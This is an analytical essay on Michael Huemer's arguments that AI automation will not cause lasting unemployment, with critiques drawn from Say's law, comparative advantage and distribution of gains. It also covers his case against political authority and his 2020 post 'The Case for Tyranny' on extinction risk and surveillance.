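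Huemer describes the halving of labor, the layoffs, the lower price and the possible rise in sales, and he concludes that people find other work. This report adds the numbers for illustration and assumes that the machine is free, the wage stays constant and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. If one firm controlled the chair market, it could keep the price at $100 and take the $5,000 a day as profit. That money could also pay for 50 jobs, but the owner would decide what those 50 people produced.

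The example also makes changing jobs look easy. A 58-year-old chair maker may never find work that pays as well. Huemer grants that some people may end up worse off, perhaps permanently, especially when a technology improves only one industry. He thinks widespread improvements are safer, presumably because everyone gains from lower prices on many goods. But a widespread technology may also eliminate the jobs that laid-off workers would move into, which matters a great deal with AI.

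### History, broken windows and Say's law

Huemer's main historical example is farming. Over 90% of people in the Middle Ages were farmers, and under 5% are today, because one modern farmer produces as much as about 100 medieval ones. On these figures, less than 1% of people could now grow a medieval amount of food for everyone. Some of the gain went into more and better food, and the rest freed people to do other work rather than leaving them unemployed.

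Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI* similarly argues that if AI replaced more than three million American truck drivers, they would find other jobs, as displaced workers have through centuries of automation. AI would have to be much more powerful and versatile than most people realize to keep them out of work permanently. This is a good reason not to expect lasting unemployment from a driving program, but it doesn't settle how a system that can learn almost any job would affect employment.

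Huemer also uses Frédéric Bastiat's story of a child who breaks a shopkeeper's window. Onlookers say the damage is good for the economy because it gives the glazier work. But the shopkeeper would have spent the money on something else, so another seller loses what the glazier gains, and the shopkeeper goes without the other purchase. Huemer thinks anyone who opposes labor-saving machines to protect jobs should, by the same logic, be pleased about broken windows. The comparison works against people who only count jobs, but someone who worries about how society divides its goods can agree that breaking windows is wasteful and still ask what will happen to glaziers who lose that work.

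Huemer explains why automation hasn't caused mass unemployment using Say's law, the principle that the total supply of goods and services equals the total demand for them. People ultimately trade what they produce for what others produce, with money as a means of exchange. A baker who bakes twice as much bread has more to offer in exchange for shoes. So when people produce more, they can also buy more, including more of each other's work.

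Huemer mentions the standard exception. If people hoard money and employers are slow to adjust prices and wages, goods go unsold and some workers lose their jobs. He considers these effects small and short-lived. He may be too confident about that, since about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, though machines aren't among the usual explanations of the Great Depression.

A more serious problem with his use of Say's law is that the law concerns total supply and demand, so it doesn't guarantee that workers will have much to spend. If an economy produces $100 worth of goods, and the owners of robots receive $95 while everyone else receives $5, supply still equals demand, because the owners can buy most of the goods from one another.

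### If AI can do the new jobs too

Huemer thinks new technology should raise the demand for whatever work people still do, and that as machines come close to doing everything, "the value of an hour of labor approaches infinity". Some defenders of technology instead answer worries about unemployment by listing new jobs, such as oiling combine harvesters or writing prompts for chatbots. Huemer finds this reply lame, because there are usually too few such jobs to replace the old ones.

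Suppose a report takes 100 hours of work. If AI does 90 of them, a person can finish a report in 10 hours. If AI does 99, a person can finish one every hour. A worker with the one skill that AI lacks could therefore become extremely productive, and well paid if the price of reports doesn't fall too far. But that worker's pay can rise for years and then collapse if AI learns to do the last hour's work for $2, because no employer will pay a person more than $2 to do it just as well.

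Huemer answers that if AI replaced every job, scarcity would end. He says nobody would want to hire people because human work could add nothing, and goods would be unlimited and free. This doesn't follow. Hardly anyone hires horses for transport today, but people still pay to travel because cars need steel and fuel. Employers could likewise stop hiring people because AI is cheaper, while land, electricity and computer chips remained scarce. Goods would still have prices, and people who owned nothing but their labor would have no income.

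One commenter on the essay defends Huemer with the principle of comparative advantage. A doctor who types faster than the receptionist still hires a receptionist, because typing would take time away from patients. AI's capacity is also limited, so it should make sense to leave some tasks to people even if AI does every task better. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so people can specialize and trade with AIs. It admits that this argument is "not a mathematical deduction" and that higher wages aren't guaranteed.

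Comparative advantage implies that people will still have something to do, but not how much the work will pay. If a robot does a receptionist's job five times as fast as a person and an hour of its time is worth $10, the person can compete only by accepting $2 an hour or less. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects on these grounds that people could keep a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Whether they could live on those wages would depend on prices. Robots might make food very cheap, or their owners might bid up the price of farmland.

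This is the best objection to Huemer's optimism about wages, but it assumes that AI can do nearly everything cheaply, including physical work. His case is strong for technology that leaves people plenty of well-paid work, but much weaker for AI that doesn't.

### Who gets the gains

Huemer considers it "very confused" to worry that five people will take all the wealth that AI produces while everyone else starves. He argues that if the owners of the robots shared nothing, the rest of us could keep growing food and making clothes for each other, as we do now. Robot farms can put ordinary farmers out of business only if people can afford to buy what the robots grow.

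The first point assumes that people would still have the land and materials they use now. If a robot farm can pay $2,000 a year for a field and an ordinary farmer can pay $500, the landlord will rent to the robot farm, and the ordinary farmer will lose the field without anyone using force. The second point assumes that the customers are ordinary people, but a robot farm could also grow fuel for its owner's jets or sell luxuries to other owners.

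Some effective altruists discussed the essay online, and one of them called the five-person scenario a strawman. This critic thought it more realistic that the richest 1% or 10% of the world, 80 million or 800 million people, would own most of the AI. Most people who aren't born to wealth get their share of economic growth by working, so if AI took their jobs, they might have to rely on charity. Another participant replied that the top 1% received 20.4% of US income before tax in 1913 and 20.7% in 2024. In between, the share fell for decades, was close to 10% in the 1970s, and then rose again. Income therefore didn't become steadily more concentrated over a century of automation, but this doesn't show what would happen if labor lost most of its value.

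Someone else in the discussion worried about what the new jobs would be like. They had met a man at a bank in India whose whole job was to open the door for people using the cash machine. A country could have full employment in jobs like this and still waste many people's working lives.

The defender of Huemer's view also offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The critic was very uncertain about timing but also expected slow progress. The critic thought that replacing more than about 20% of current jobs in rich countries would take major advances in robotics, which probably wouldn't come within ten years. The two disagreed much more about who would benefit from AI than about when it would arrive.

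Huemer ends with graphs of English wages since 1200, US median wages since 1979 and US unemployment since 1948. They support his claim that past technology made workers richer, but nearly all the data comes from before AI could do much office work.

The critic in the online discussion also cited evidence that labor's share of income had been declining for 20 to 30 years, while granting that economists dispute the data and the causes. A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay. If national income rises from $100 to $104 while labor's share falls from 50% to 49%, workers' total income rises from $50 to about $51. So Huemer could be right that workers are getting richer even if his critics are right that owners are gaining faster. AI can't explain most of the decline in labor's share, because it began long before ChatGPT.

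### Teaching

Searches found no post by Huemer on student cheating, grading or AI in academic work, although he is a professor. The closest title in Huemer and Fileva's summer 2026 archive is Huemer's "The State of the Humanities in America" (11 July).

### The case against political authority

If AI did leave many people without an income, the usual proposal is that governments would support them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, part of the "default solution". It also warns that when people's labor has no market value, the powerful have less reason to care about them, and a ruling class could become permanent. AI Impacts doubts that owning capital would protect people for long, because AI could also beat them at investing and politics.

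Huemer doesn't discuss a basic income in the jobs essay. But a week later, in *What If There Is No Authority?* (May 2026), he compared government welfare programs to stealing from your neighbors to fund a charity. His argument there rests on three premises:

1. It is wrong to coerce people without a good reason, such as consent, self-defense, defense of innocent people or the need to prevent extreme consequences.
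2. Almost everything a government does is coercive, because it enforces its laws with threats of violence.
3. No government has authority, a special moral right to coerce people when a private person would have no right to.

Huemer thinks that if it would be wrong for a private person to do something, it is also wrong for the government to do it. For example, he thinks imprisoning drug users is just as bad as locking a neighbor in your basement for a year, for his own good, because he takes recreational drugs. He says the same of imprisoning prostitutes and of taking people's money to subsidize companies.

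Most people who reject his conclusion reject the third premise. A common reply is that you consent to the government by living in its territory, since you could move to Antarctica instead. In a 2013 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Huemer argued that this reply assumes the state owns the territory or has some other right to make people leave. He said nobody can show that without first showing that the state has authority.

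Huemer argues that since every attempt to justify the state's authority seems to fail, the best explanation is that it has none, and that psychological biases make people believe it does. The failures alone wouldn't prove much, since philosophers have never agreed on why the past is a guide to the future, and hardly anyone concludes that it isn't. His argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about biases. By his own principle of phenomenal conservatism, people to whom the state seems to have authority have some reason to believe it does, unless something like a bias undercuts that impression.

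Huemer calls himself an anarcho-capitalist, meaning he would let competing private agencies protect people's rights. But he says his argument also allows for a minimal state. Anyone may use force to stop a murderer, so a government may too. If a society would collapse without a single government, the government could even ban rival agencies and collect the minimum necessary taxes, because preventing a vastly worse outcome justifies coercion.

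A commenter objects that this exception would justify much more than a minimal state. A tax that delays a rich person's second home might also be justified if it keeps somebody else from going hungry. The objection has some force, though by common-sense morality it is usually wrong to rob a rich neighbor to feed a poor one. If AI put hundreds of millions of people at risk of starving, it would be much harder to deny that the consequences were extreme.

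### "The Case for Tyranny"

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) presents an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He published it on fakenous.net on 11 July 2020 and asked readers for a good response. He worries that technology will someday let one person destroy humanity cheaply and easily.

Huemer begins by estimating how many future lives are at stake. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of 100 million lives.

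He then argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and that people can nearly always use it for bad purposes. A device that lets anyone design a cute, long-lived kitten might also let anyone design a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. He gives AI one sentence, as another example of technology that people can use to work out how to save lives or how to destroy them. He isn't worried here about an AI that acts on its own.

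Once anyone can destroy the world, Huemer expects someone to do it almost immediately, because there are so many people and they are so different. As a hypothetical example, if each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying, and every attempt succeeded, humanity would have only about a 1-in-3,000 chance of surviving the year. For an even chance of surviving a century, the yearly chance per person would have to be slightly below one in a trillion. When a reader suggested better moral education, Huemer replied that culture already teaches people not to murder, and that this makes murder rare but not rare enough.

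He considers three solutions:

- Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons. But they may not recognize every dangerous technology in time.
- People could build defenses. But Huemer thinks destroying things is generally easier and cheaper than protecting them.
- Everyone, including government officials, could be under constant watch, so that others could step in when someone started trying to destroy the world.

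Huemer leaves a fourth option blank for readers to fill in. One reader suggests making sellers of dangerous technology liable for what buyers do with it, which would give sellers a strong reason to check their customers. That could help with ordinary weapons, but the threat of a lawsuit would do little good if a single mistake kills everyone. Another reader suggests monitoring the machines instead of the people, and Huemer replies that people would find a way to disable the software.

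Several readers point out that governments can destroy the world too. Huemer agrees, but thinks we would be far safer if only the largest governments had the technology than if every individual did, because most people in almost any large group want to live.

This doesn't contradict his case against political authority. If constant surveillance were the only way to prevent extinction, it would fall under the exception for extreme consequences, and the government wouldn't need any special authority to carry it out. The difficulty is deciding how likely the catastrophe has to be for the exception to apply. By the arithmetic in the 2020 post, preventing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth 100 million lives. But by common-sense morality, it would be wrong to lock up a neighbor because of a one-in-a-million chance that he will end the world. If expected deaths alone could justify coercion,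 the exception might apply so often that little of the presumption against coercion would remain.

### Regulating AI

Searches found no post in which Huemer says whether governments should license AI developers, ban dangerous models or pause AI development. In his essay on jobs, he argues that saving labor is not a reason to resist AI, but this argument does not directly apply to laws meant to prevent disasters.

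His political philosophy doesn't settle the question either. Under it, people may stop a neighbor from building a bomb that could destroy the street, but not from writing bad poetry with a chatbot. Two people could accept all three of his premises and still disagree about a ban on training more powerful AI, because they disagree about whether such training is more like writing the poetry or building the bomb.
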